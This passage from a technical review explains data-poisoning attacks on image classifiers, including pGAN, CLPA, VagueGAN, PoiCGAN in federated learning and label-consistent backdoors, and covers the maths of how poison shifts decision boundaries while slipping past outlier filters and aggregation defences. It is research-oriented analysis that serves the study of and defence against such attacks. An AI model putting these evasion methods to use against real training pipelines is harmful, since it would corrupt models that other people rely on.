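| Split | 0 | −0.025 | −0.1 |
| Errors on "−" | 15.87% | 16.48% | 18.41% |
| Errors on "+" | 15.87% | 15.27% | 13.57% |
| Total error | 15.87% | 15.87% | 15.99% |
| Variance of the "+" training data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.71 |

With the points at 0, errors on "−" rise by 0.6 percentage points, but the total error rises by less than 0.01 points because errors on "+" fall by almost as much. The clean split already minimises the total error, so a small shift $s$ adds only about $0.12\,s^2$ to it, compared with about $0.24\,s$ to the errors on "−". Ambiguous poison therefore suits an error-specific attack much better than an availability attack.

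Moving the points to −3 puts them four times as far from the "+" mean, which makes the shift four times as large. Errors on "−" rise by 2.5 percentage points, and the total error rises by 0.12 percentage points, sixteen times as much as before. But the points are easy to find. A genuine "+" example falls that low about once in 32,000 draws, and a filter based on the clean distribution that discards anything more than three standard deviations from the mean would remove them all. The same filter would keep every point placed at 0, because those are only one standard deviation from the mean, and they don't noticeably change the variance of the class.

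The boundary shifts by half the product of the poisoned share of the class and the poison's distance from the class mean. An attacker can make up for a shorter distance with a larger share, but it takes 20% of the class at 0 to match the shift from 5% at −3. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) proves a similar rule for linear classifiers, where moving some of a class's points a long way has the same effect as moving all of them a proportionally shorter way. The best attack moves the chosen points as far as the rules allow. The experiments with the boot pictures measured the same trade-off between an attack's strength and its concealment.

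Even a defender who knew where the split should be would struggle to notice a shift of −0.025, because chance alone typically moves the midpoint by about 0.022 with 1,000 clean examples per class.

The distance between the classes also matters. With means at −3 and +3, the same 5% at 0 moves the split three times as far, to −0.075, but errors on "−" rise by only 0.04 points because hardly any inputs lie near the split. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) proves a general version for two bell curves on a line. The larger the gap between the means relative to the spread, the less harm the best possible attack can typically do. A related theorem in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that the closer a test input is to a tie between its two nearest class centres, the smaller the share of poison that is enough to change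 its prediction, whatever the defence.

Logistic regression behaves much like the midpoint classifier, although it is trained with gradients. On the clean data, each poisoned point at 0 has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, compared with an average of about 0.22 for a genuine "+" example. Replacing 5% of the class with poisoned points moves the split to about −0.03, slightly further than with the midpoint classifier.

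### Flexible classifiers bend and memorise

The midpoint classifier has only one adjustable number, so every poisoned point moves the entire boundary. A deep network can change its output in one region and leave the rest alone. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analysed this with kernel ridge regression, a method that serves as a model of very wide networks. Its prediction is a weighted sum of similarities $k$ between the input and each training example. If $m$ poisoned samples with label value $y_t$ sit together at $\zeta$ and dominate the change at a test input $x_0$, they shift the prediction there by

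$$\Delta f(x_0) = k(x_0,\zeta)\; y_t\; \frac{m}{c + k(\zeta,\zeta)\,m},$$

where $c$ grows with the size of the training set and with the strength of regularisation. A common choice of similarity is $k = e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between two inputs and $\ell$ a fixed length scale. At a distance of $\ell$, the poison keeps 61% of its strength, and at $3\ell$ it keeps about 1%. Adding more copies helps less and less.

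Granziol's poisoned samples have plainly wrong labels and carry a trigger, so they are not ambiguous. But the formula depends only on the samples' positions and labels. Near a boundary, the clean prediction is close to zero, so a small change is enough to flip it. Granziol also proves that poison very close to its target barely changes the curvature of the loss there, so defences based on unusual curvature do not detect it.

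In principle, local bending can make ambiguous poison far more harmful than the worked example suggests. A perfectly flexible classifier with unlimited data would give each input whichever label is most common at that spot. Just left of 0 the classes are almost tied, so a few additional "+" labels would make "+" the majority. An attacker who spreads the same 5% thinly over this stretch, using just enough at each point, can change the classifier's output to "+" everywhere from −0.44 to 0. Errors on "−" then rise from 16% to about 29%, and the total error rises to about 18%. Even at −0.44 the true probability of "+" is 29%, so individual labels remain debatable.

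Images are much less favourable to the attacker because the boundary is a huge surface in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and each poisoned sample affects only a small patch of it. This may partly explain why ten poisoned points among 1,000 digits barely changed a deep network's error in the 2017 experiments.

A network can also memorise a poisoned sample. Once it gives the sample's label a probability near one, the weight $1-p_y$ is almost zero and the pull ends, perhaps without much change elsewhere. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) finds that networks can memorise a lot of label noise and keep a high test accuracy, yet small changes to their inputs fool them more easily. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved a comparable result for linear models with more parameters than the data can determine. Such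 a model can predict well on ordinary inputs and still be vulnerable to altered ones, even when the true rule is not vulnerable. Checking test accuracy would miss this damage, as it would miss the one-sided damage in the example.

### Hard and soft labels

A hard label names a single class, while a soft label gives each class a share, such as $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a picture that could equally be a boot or a sneaker. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (2026) derives the same gradient formula for soft labels, except that $q_k$ is now the share of class $k$. If the classifier is undecided about the picture and the label is $(0.5, 0.5)$, then $p - q$ is zero and the picture has no pull. With the hard label "boot", the same picture pulls with a weight of 0.5. If the classifier is 90% sure that the picture is a boot, the soft label pulls the classifier back towards uncertainty with a weight of 0.4.

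Hard labels on ambiguous samples needn't shift the boundary if the labels are balanced between the classes. In the worked example, suppose points at 0 replace 2.5% of each class, with half of them labeled "+" and half "−". The class means move to 0.975 and −0.975, and the split stays at 0.

Hard labels can still harm the classifier when they are balanced. *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) treats each hard label as one random draw from the correct soft label, and warns that standard training on such draws can produce overconfident classifiers that do worse on new data. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares hard and soft labels on three collections of images and text in which annotators often disagree. Soft labels made from the annotators' votes gave equal or better accuracy on all three, and reduced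 the average divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the votes by 32%.

One experiment used generated digits that come closest to the samples an attacker would use. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) took images that a variational autoencoder had decoded from blends of two digits' latent codes. An existing digit classifier had labelled them. In the experiment, 480 people judged a selection of digits, with about six answers per image, and they disagreed on 80.5% of the generated ones. For about a third of these images, the majority chose a different digit from the classifier's label.

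Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small networks on the same images of simple digits with different labels. On images that the annotators disagreed about, the best network agreed with the human majority 56.3% of the time after training on the original labels, 60.7% after training on majority votes, and 65.1% after training on soft labels. Replacing majority votes with soft labels raised agreement by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points across the three networks. The researchers caution against expecting the same results from photographs or text.

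### Boundary samples that improve a classifier

Mixup is the simplest way to train on in-between samples. It fades two training images into each other pixel by pixel, giving the first a random share $\lambda$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), mixup improves a classifier's accuracy and makes its probabilities more trustworthy, though training takes longer. However, each mixup image is two images laid over each other.

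Carlesso, Patulea and colleagues (2025), in *GeMix*, replaced the pixel blend with a conditional GAN. They trained it on 30,000 chest scans showing COVID-19, other pneumonia or neither, always with a single class as input. To generate images, they gave it blended labels that averaged 50% for one class and 25% for each of the others, and used each blend as the image's soft label. They added 30,000 of these images to 24,000 real ones. Their main measure was macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, then averages across classes.

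| Network | Real images only | With pixel blends | With GAN images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.919 | 0.899 | 0.921 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.902 | 0.898 | 0.902 |

The GAN images helped one network and made little or no difference to the other two, while pixel blends made two of the three worse. Training on the GAN images alone gave scores of only 0.47 to 0.53. No radiologist checked whether the scans looked plausible, or whether a scan labeled half COVID-19 looked half like COVID-19.

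Other researchers have used boundary samples with hard labels to protect classifiers against evasion attacks. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, added a term to the loss of a conditional GAN:

$$L_G + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the existing classifier's probabilities $p_\theta$ are from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every class the same probability. Lowering this divergence moves the generated images towards the boundary, while the GAN's ordinary loss, $L_G$, keeps them realistic and close to the requested class. The researchers then trained the classifier further on these images, labelled with the requested class.

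On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong evasion attack rose from 1.6% to 80.2%, almost the same as the 80.9% on clean images. This is suspiciously good, because training directly on attacked images, a standard defence, reached only 38.9% in the same test, and Sun and colleagues tried only three standard attacks, none tailored to their defence. The loss of accuracy on clean images is more informative here. It was 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on MNIST and 5.5 on Fashion-MNIST, and they attribute it partly to generated images that did not match their labels, which in effect slightly poisoned the training set.

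In *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*, Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019) took a classifier's internal features for a real image of a digit, shifted them towards another class, decoded the result into an image and kept the original label. After the classifier was trained on 4,500 images with a very small shift, its accuracy on MNIST rose from 99.13% to 99.34%. Larger shifts lowered accuracy, which the researchers attributed to more ambiguous images. The gain is doubtful because they made the training images from part of the test set. A later version of the method, *LADDER* (2022), showed no gain, with an accuracy of 99.12%. Its clean accuracy varied by no more than 1.56 points across shifts ranging from almost nothing to a size at which the classifier in the earlier study assigned nearly every image to another class. The altered images came equally from all ten digits, so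 the experiment is close to the balanced case in which ambiguous samples do little harm.

The clearest benefit comes from samples that are hard for the classifier but correctly labelled. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers entirely on images from a diffusion model. Whenever progress stalled, they generated more images, steering towards ones the current classifier was least certain about. On the thousand-class ImageNet, 6.5 million of these images gave 54.1% accuracy, while earlier work needed 64 million unsteered images to reach 54%. Real photographs gave 82.6%. In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit when adding synthetic images to real data. They generated new versions of only the 30–40% of examples that a network was slow to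 learn, and accuracy rose by up to 2.8%.

Many of the steered images were unambiguous to people. Early in training, the hard images of school buses showed them in odd colours or grey, and later ones showed unusual shapes or viewpoints. A person can still recognise a grey school bus, so the label is right and the image's strong influence on training corrects the classifier. When Askari-Hemmat and colleagues steered the generator too strongly towards uncertainty, accuracy fell again, probably because it began to produce harmful outliers.

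## Generators trained to damage a classifier

An ordinary conditional generator mostly produces typical boots, which hardly move a classifier's boundary. Muñoz-González and colleagues included a classifier in the GAN's training to get more harmful images. Their method, pGAN, steers the generator towards images that look like real boots but that the classifier has trouble classifying as boots. pGAN produced the boot pictures and a set of digits that look partway between a 3 and a 5.

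Later GAN attacks are also designed to damage a classifier without being noticed, but most are not meant to produce images between two classes. CLPA generates images that look right to people but that classifiers mislabel. VagueGAN generates noisy images that keep their original labels, and PoiCGAN generates images of one class labeled as another.

### How pGAN combines concealment and damage

pGAN trains a generator $G$, a discriminator $D$ and a classifier $C$ together. The attacker first picks the label that the poison will carry, say 5. The generator turns random noise $z$ into images for that label, and the discriminator compares them only with genuine 5s. So far this is an ordinary conditional GAN, with the objective

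$$V = \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))] + \mathbb{E}_{x \mid 5}[\log D(x)].$$

The classifier trains on genuine images of every class, mixed with a share $\lambda$ of generated images labelled 5. If $\ell_C(x, y)$ is its loss on an image $x$ with label $y$, its objective is

$$W = -\Big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z[\ell_C(G(z), 5)] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\ell_C(x,y)]\Big).$$

Because of the minus sign, a classifier that fits the mixed data well has a high $W$. The complete problem is

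$$\min_G \max_{D,\,C} \; \alpha V + (1-\alpha) W.$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between concealment and damage. At $\alpha = 1$ the classifier has no influence and pGAN is a standard conditional GAN. At $\alpha = 0$ the discriminator has no influence, so nothing keeps the images close to genuine 5s.

Only two terms depend on the generator. For each image, training lowers

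$$\alpha \log(1 - D(G(z))) - (1-\alpha)\,\lambda\, \ell_C(G(z), 5).$$

An image scores well if the discriminator takes it for a genuine 5, or if the classifier gives the label 5 a low probability.

The bi-level scheme aims for a high loss on clean, held-out images after the victim has finished training, whereas pGAN maximises the loss on the poison while the classifier is still learning. pGAN's approach needs much less computation, because the attacker doesn't have to work out how each poisoned point changes the finished classifier. It also makes some sense, since an image whose label gets a low probability has a large effect on the parameter updates. But a high loss on the poison doesn't guarantee harm to clean images. A deep network may memorise an unusual 5 and still classify other digits as before, and pGAN's objective doesn't penalise the generator for producing such images.

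In the image experiments, Muñoz-González and colleagues updated the discriminator and the classifier four times for every update of the generator. They couldn't use the discriminator's accuracy to decide when to stop training. In a standard GAN, that accuracy should approach 50%, but it stays higher in pGAN because the generated images are meant to differ somewhat from genuine ones.

The share $\lambda$ is a setting for training the generator, and the attacker may later insert a different amount of poison. If $\lambda$ is small, the classifier's term is weak compared with the discriminator's, and the generator produces ordinary, harmless 5s. The researchers therefore recommend a large $\lambda$ even for an attack that will use little poison, and they usually set it to 90% of the poisoned class's share of the data. With two equally common classes, $\lambda$ is then 0.45, and generated images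 have about 62% of the total weight of everything labelled 5.

They tested this setting on 3s and 5s with $\alpha = 0.2$, always inserting 20% poison into the final training set. Generators trained with a small $\lambda$ did less damage. The damage was also slightly lower when $\lambda$ equalled the full share of the class than when it was 90% of that share. The reason for this pattern is less clear. The researchers attribute it to weak gradients from the classifier, but the algorithm in their appendix leaves $\lambda$ out of the generator's update. In that algorithm, $\lambda$ can affect the generator only through what the classifier has learned.

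### Why the samples drift between the classes

The objective doesn't mention a boundary or ask for an image that two classes fit equally well. In-between images result from two opposing pressures, which the example with two bell curves, centred at −1 and +1, can illustrate. Suppose the attacker places one point $x$ with the label "+". To keep the calculation simple, let the classifier know the true probabilities, and let the log-density of the "+" class stand in for the discriminator. The attacker then maximises

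$$-\alpha\,\frac{(x-1)^2}{2} + (1-\alpha)\log\!\left(1 + e^{-2x}\right).$$

The part weighted by $\alpha$ measures how typical the point is of genuine "+" examples, and the other part is the classifier's loss on the point. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point's best position for each $\alpha$.

| Weight α | Best position of the poison | True probability of "+" there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 88% |
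| 2/3 | 0.84 | 84% |
| 1/2 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 1/3 | −2.99 | 0.3% |
| 0 | no limit | 0% |

As $\alpha$ falls, the poison moves from the centre of its own class, through the region where the classes overlap, to the far side, where its label is plainly wrong. The penalty for leaving the class grows with the square of the distance, while the classifier's loss grows only linearly, so any positive $\alpha$ keeps the poison at a finite distance. With $\alpha = 0$ there is no penalty, and the point moves away indefinitely. Only a narrow range of weights gives ambiguous points here, since the best position moves from 0.76 to −1.94 as $\alpha$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

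Muñoz-González and colleagues saw the same sequence when they trained pGAN on two slightly overlapping Gaussian clouds in a plane, with 500 points from each cloud and logistic regression as the classifier. At $\alpha = 1$ the poison matched the genuine points of its class, and lower values moved it towards the overlap. At $\alpha = 0.2$ most of the poisoned points were still close enough to genuine ones not to count as outliers, but at $\alpha = 0$ the poison ended up far from the overlap. The researchers concluded that pGAN doesn't only interpolate between the two classes but also searches for places near the boundary where the classifier is weak.

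They add that $\alpha = 0$ would give very different results with a non-linear classifier, whose loss need not keep growing in one direction. In their digit experiments, which used a deep network as the classifier, $\alpha = 0$ produced images labelled 5 that looked like 3s. Their pixels were still close to those of genuine 5s, since the two digits share most of their strokes.

In the objective as written, the generator's penalty for being detected is limited because $\log(1 - D)$ never rises above zero, whereas the loss of a linear classifier has no upper limit. In theory, the generator's best strategy for any $\alpha$ below 1 would therefore be to produce an extreme outlier. In practice, the researchers trained the generator to maximise $\log D$ instead, a common change in GANs that gives stronger gradients early in training, when the images are still poor. Here it also helps keep the poison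 near the genuine data, because it removes the upper limit on the penalty for obvious fakes.

In the experiment with the two clouds, the researchers trained a new logistic regression on 40 genuine points and 8 poisoned ones, without any filter. Poison made without concealment ($\alpha = 0$) was very effective, but poison with any concealment did very little harm. This fits the worked example, in which points at the tie moved the boundary only a quarter as far as points deep inside the other class.

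### What pGAN did to digit and shoe classifiers

Muñoz-González and colleagues ran their main tests on 3s and 5s from MNIST and on sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. They labelled the poison "5" or "ankle boot". The classifier was a network with two hidden layers, trained on 500 images per class, but the attacker replaced some of the 5s or ankle boots with generated images. The defender used another 500 genuine images per class to filter the training data. The researchers trained five generators for each value of $\alpha$ and ran each attack ten times per generator.

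With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 40% poison, the error on digits rose from 2.5% to more than 12%. The poison made up 40% of the whole training set, or 400 of the 500 images labelled 5, so only 100 genuine 5s remained. The loss of genuine 5s can't explain the whole increase, because generators with a higher $\alpha$ replaced just as many and did less damage. The attack did less harm on shoes, although the clean error there was higher, at 4.75%. The researchers take this as a sign that the shape of the problem matters as well as the distance between the classes.

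The generated digits shown for $\alpha = 0.3$ combined features of both classes. Some looked like a 5 with a few traits of a 3. Others looked like a 3 and differed from genuine 5s only in the upper stroke, so a person checking them would probably dispute the label. pGAN therefore produces some mislabelled images as well as in-between ones, and a lower $\alpha$ shifts the mix towards the other class. The strongest results come from $\alpha = 0.1$, the lowest value in the main tests, where labels should be easiest to dispute.

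The filter scored each image by its distance from the nearest trusted images of the same class. Its threshold was meant to keep 95% of genuine images, or 90% in a stricter version. For $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, both versions discarded a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine digits. People write 5s in many unusual ways, and those images lie far from most others, but the generator rarely produced unusual images. Tightening the threshold would therefore have removed a larger share of the genuine data than of the poison. This result applies to one filter based on pixel distances, and other filters use different criteria.

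Muñoz-González and colleagues compared pGAN with label flipping rather than with optimised bi-level attacks, which would have needed too much computation on networks of this size. Unrestricted flipping would probably do more damage than pGAN where no defence exists, but it is easier to detect, so they devised a stealthier version. It relabelled the genuine digits of one class that lay closest to the average image of the other. pGAN with $\alpha = 0.1$ raised the total error more than this method did. The stealthier flipping increased mistakes in both directions, while pGAN mainly made the classifier misclassify 3s as 5s, as one would expect when all the poison is labelled 5. Because the researchers devised the rival method themselves, the comparison is weak evidence of how pGAN would fare against the best inconspicuous label flipping.

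With the poison fixed at 20% of the whole set, the gap between the clean and the poisoned classifier narrowed as the number of training images rose from 1,000 to 10,000. The researchers attribute this to classifiers being more stable when trained on more data. A midpoint classifier would not recover in this way, because how far its boundary shifts depends only on the poisoned share. A deep network can use the additional genuine digits to draw a finer boundary around the poison, which probably explains part of the narrowing.

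In the last test, the attacker wanted a ten-digit classifier to classify 3s as 5s. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained pGAN with a surrogate classifier that covered only 3s and 5s, because generating poison against all ten classes would have spread the effort over many kinds of error. They then inserted the generated images into a training set of 10,000 digits. At 4% poison, the share of 3s classified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%.

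| Test | Poison in the whole set | Poison among images labelled 5 | Error measured | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 5 | 40% | 80% | All errors | 2.5% | over 12% |
| Ten digits | 4% | roughly 40% | 3 read as 5 | 1.1% | 13.1% |

Overall accuracy fell only slightly in the ten-digit test. The share of 3s classified correctly dropped by 11 percentage points, but only about one digit in ten is a 3, so this added about 1.1 points to the total error. All 400 poisoned images were labelled 5, so although they were only 4% of the training set, they made up roughly two fifths of the 5s.

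These tests favoured the attacker, who knew the training data and the victim classifier's design and assigned the labels. Even in the ten-digit test, the surrogate had the same hidden layers as the victim. All the images were small, greyscale and centred, so we can't tell from these results whether the method would work on photographs.

### CLPA: images that classifiers already get wrong

In *CLPA*, Zhao and Lao (2022) sought an availability attack whose samples look correctly labelled. Most earlier availability attacks relied on distorted images or wrong labels, which a person or a filter can often catch. Every trained classifier misclassifies some genuine images that have correct labels and look normal to people. Zhao and Lao call these images "natural poisoned data" and modelled their poison on them, instead of weighing a discriminator against a classifier's loss.

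The bell curves show how genuine examples can act as poison. With the boundary at 0, about 16% of "+" examples fall on the wrong side, at −0.53 on average. If the attacker replaces 5% of the "+" training data with more examples like these, the estimated mean of the class falls from 1 to about 0.92. The boundary then moves to −0.038, one and a half times as far as the same number of points at 0 would move it. Each added point could have been drawn from the "+" class, so none is suspicious on its own, and the harm comes from having too many of them.

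To make such images in quantity, Zhao and Lao trained a GAN in two phases. For ImageNet, they started from a ready-made BigGAN and then fine-tuned it with a triplet loss. In its usual form, this loss compares three items:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(a, p) - d(a, n) + m\big).$$

Here $a$ is the item being adjusted, $p$ is an example it should resemble, $n$ is one it should not resemble, $d$ measures distance, and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once $a$ is closer to $p$ than to $n$ by at least $m$. CLPA uses this loss to bring the generated images close to the distribution of natural poisoned data. A discriminator alone can't do this, because naturally misclassified images are a small part of what it classifies as real.

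CLPA's images therefore need not be ambiguous to people. A photograph of a cat in an odd pose may clearly show a cat and still lie on the dog side of a classifier's boundary. Zhao and Lao found the attack effective against several types of network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They describe the poisoned images as plausible to human viewers. The images also got past a defence that uses singular value decomposition to find samples that stand out along the main directions in which the data varies.

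This finding seems to conflict with that of Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, who found that hard but correctly labelled images helped a classifier. Generated "cat" images that really show cats should help too, at least in small numbers. They could do harm if the attacker added so many unusual cats that they crowded out the ordinary ones, or if the generator produced images that were no longer quite cats. In the second case, the labels only look right, and the samples are closer to pGAN's in-between images than their description suggests.

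It is also hard to lower overall accuracy with plausibly labeled samples. In the bell-curve example, the natural poison raises the errors on "−" by 0.9 percentage points but lowers the errors on "+" by nearly as much. A large loss of accuracy would require more flexible classifiers, whose boundaries can bend in many places. Data owners can try to stop others from training on their pictures with a related kind of availability attack, which adds imperceptible changes to existing images. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2024) reports that earlier attacks of this type also have difficulty, failing when the owner can alter only part of the training set, and presents a new method for that situation.

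### Federated learning: concealing the model instead of the image

In federated learning, many parties, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages the returned models into a new global one. Only the client sees its images, so an attacker who controls a client has little need to make the labels look correct. But the server can examine the returned models and may exclude those that differ too much from the rest, so the attacker has to keep the returned model similar to the others.

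VagueGAN (2023), which is unrelated to a 2025 attack of the same name on image generators, makes noisy training images to damage a classifier. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe it in detail and propose a defence in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*. The attacker trains a conditional GAN on the images of a client they control, then replaces those images with generated ones, keeping the original labels. The generated images are blurred, noisy versions of their own class, so they are neither between classes nor mislabelled in the ordinary sense. The noise follows the statistics of the client's data, which the researchers argue makes it less conspicuous than random pixel noise.

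They wanted to control the noise with a "suppression factor" $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, which changes the GAN's objective to

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log((1+\kappa)D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - (1+\kappa)D(G(z)))].$$

The theory behind this factor doesn't hold up. If we write $D'$ for $(1+\kappa)D$, the formula becomes the ordinary GAN objective, and its solution is a generator that reproduces the real distribution, whatever the value of $\kappa$. Sun and colleagues instead set $D = \tfrac12$ at the solution and conclude that

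$$p_g(x) = \frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}\, p_d(x),$$

where $p_g$ and $p_d$ are the densities of generated and real images. For $\kappa = 0.2$, the value they suggest, the probabilities of all generated images would then add up to two thirds instead of one. The factor can still affect how training proceeds, and they report that in their experiments it influenced the quality of the images. Much of the vagueness probably comes from their other main control, which is to stop training before the generator has fully learned the data.

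Sun and colleagues measured concealment by reducing each client's model to two coordinates and calculating the distance between the average malicious model and the average honest one. Noisier images did more damage but increased this distance. In tests on five image collections, from MNIST to a small version of ImageNet, they found that VagueGAN balanced damage and concealment better than the attacks they compared it with. These included PoisonGAN, which generates realistic images to enlarge a client's data and then relies on ordinary label flipping.

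VagueGAN's weakness is that images from one generator resemble each other, so a client that trains on them round after round returns models that vary unusually little. To detect this, Sun and colleagues track the average position of each client's models over several rounds and how widely the models scatter around it. The defence depends on the attacker using the same generator throughout, and they acknowledge that an attacker who varied the settings might escape detection.

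*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on surface-defect classifiers that factories and utilities train jointly. The attack aims to make the classifier mistake one chosen source class for a chosen target class, and it abandons plausible labels to do so. The attacker relabels all source images with the target label before training a conditional GAN. The discriminator learns to accept source images under that label, so the generator produces source images when given the target label. Genuine target images also enter the training with their own label, so the generator learns a mixture. But the algorithm draws as many source images as images of all the other classes together. With six equally common classes, about five in six of the genuine images under the target label show the source class. The generated images are mostly source images with the wrong label, and Liu and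 colleagues describe them as growing more similar to the source class as training continues.

The experiments used photographs of power line equipment, steel surfaces and material textures. Eight of the 20 clients were malicious, and from round 50 of 200 they trained only on generated images. On average, the global model classified 83.97% of source images as the target class. Three earlier attacks had success rates between 15.57 and 30.8 percentage points lower. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the 83.97% success rate as the improvement over those attacks.) Average accuracy fell by just under 9 points, compared with more than 20 for the earlier attacks.

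Liu and colleagues then tested one defence on each dataset. Krum keeps the updates closest to the majority, RLR adjusts the learning rate when clients behave abnormally, and FLAME groups similar models and adds noise.

| Images and defence | PoiCGAN's success rate | Best earlier attack | Accuracy under PoiCGAN | Accuracy without attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lines, FLAME | 56.5% | 13.0% | 86.2% | 88.4% |
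| Steel, RLR | 70.0% | 55.0% | 77.3% | 94.4% |
| Textures, Krum | 75.0% | 25.0% | 87.8% | 99.2% |

PoiCGAN succeeded more often than the earlier attacks in all three tests, but it was not always inconspicuous. On steel, it lowered accuracy to 17 points below the clean level, compared with 6 to 12 points for the earlier attacks, and a server that checks accuracy might notice the drop. The tests were also small. The success rates on power lines are consistent with a source class of only 23 test images, in which case 56.5% would be 13 images.

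On the texture images, Liu and colleagues found that a partly trained generator worked best. At 200 rounds of training, the attack succeeded on 80% of source images and left accuracy close to 90%. After too few rounds, the images lacked the features of the source class, so the classifier couldn't learn to connect those features with the target label. If training went on too long, the images were almost indistinguishable from real source images, and the attack became ordinary label flipping, which was less successful. The researchers suggest that accurate source images with the wrong label conflict more strongly with what the model learns from honest clients.

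On the power line images, PoiCGAN's malicious models were on average more than five times closer to the honest ones than those of any earlier attack tested, by the two-coordinate measure that Sun and colleagues used. The tests did not include a defence that checks how much a client's models vary from round to round. Since PoiCGAN's clients also train on a generator's output, that check might expose them even when their models are close to the honest ones.

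## Moving real examples through latent space

pGAN generates its poisoned images from random noise. An attacker can also start from a genuine example, find a latent code that reproduces it, change the code and decode the result. The attacker then chooses which example to alter, what to alter in it and how far. The best-known attack of this kind plants a backdoor using images whose labels look right.

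### Why correctly labelled images make a poor backdoor

The original backdoor attack (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) stamps a small black-and-white pattern on training images of various classes and labels them all with one target class, such as "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, 2019) reproduced it on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough for the attack to work. But most of the images are plainly mislabelled, and anyone who looked at a truck labelled "bird" would notice the error.

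Stamping the pattern only on genuine birds keeps all the labels right, but the attack then hardly works. Even with the pattern on a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a bird without the pattern, so learning the pattern does little to reduce its training error. Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the pattern.

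A small calculation shows why this should help. Suppose a classifier's log-odds for the target class are $m + b$, where $m$ is the evidence in the image itself and $b$ is the weight of the trigger. Log-odds of 0 mean a tie, and log-odds of 4 mean a probability of 98%. Each training step raises $b$ in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the label. For simplicity, suppose training changes only $b$ and stops once the poisoned images reach 99%, where $m + b = 4.6$. The attacker then puts the trigger on a test image that the classifier is 98% sure belongs to another class, so $m = -4$.

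| Target-class probability of the poisoned images without the trigger | Evidence $m$ | Trigger weight $b$ after training | Target-class probability of the triggered test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4 | 0.6 | 3% |
| 50% | 0 | 4.6 | 64% |
| 12% | −2 | 6.6 | 93% |

During training, the trigger gains only as much weight as it takes to classify the poisoned images under their label. A trigger learned on easily classified bird images is therefore far too weak to outweigh strong evidence for another class at test time. Images on which the classifier is tied between classes produce a much stronger trigger, and images it misclassifies produce the strongest. A real network can also memorise the hard images themselves, in which case the trigger gains less weight.

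Turner and colleagues checked what their networks had learned by tracking the loss on 300 hard images of cars during training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. The loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout, so the networks were relying heavily on the trigger and had not learned to recognise those cars. These images were made with small pixel changes rather than a GAN, but the same reasoning applies to both methods.

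### Finding the code of a real photograph

One of their two ways to make an image harder uses a GAN. Since a GAN has no encoder, the attacker has to search for a code whose output resembles the given image $x_i$:

$$z_i = \arg\min_z \|x_i - G(z)\|_2.$$

This search is called GAN inversion. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) explains that it is hard because the generator is usually a non-linear network with many layers. The search has to start from a guess and correct it repeatedly, although it can process a batch of images in parallel. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add in their survey *GAN Inversion* that the objective is generally not convex, so a search that keeps lowering the objective may stop at a poor code.

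Researchers have also trained encoders to predict the code directly. According to Xia and colleagues, this is much faster and takes far less computation than searching for the code, but it loses more detail and sometimes turns a face into a different person's. Hybrid methods start with an encoder's prediction and refine it by searching. A code that reproduces the image accurately may still not be useful to the attacker, who also needs the image to change sensibly when the code moves.

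Even a perfect search would leave some error. A code has far fewer numbers than an image has pixels, so the generator can produce only a small fraction of all possible images and can only approximate most photographs. Turner and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent for each image. To improve the reconstructions, they trained a separate GAN on each pair of classes, though a single GAN for all classes gave similar results. The reconstructions still differed noticeably from the originals.

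Inversion has since spread to diffusion models, where it means recovering the noise from which the model would generate a given image. *Image Inversion* (2025) surveys inversion for both GANs and diffusion models. In *DeepInv*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) still describe recovering the noise as challenging, and train a network to predict it step by step.

### Moving a fifth of the way

Let $z_1$ be the code of an image from the target class and $z_2$ the code of an image from another class. The poisoned image is

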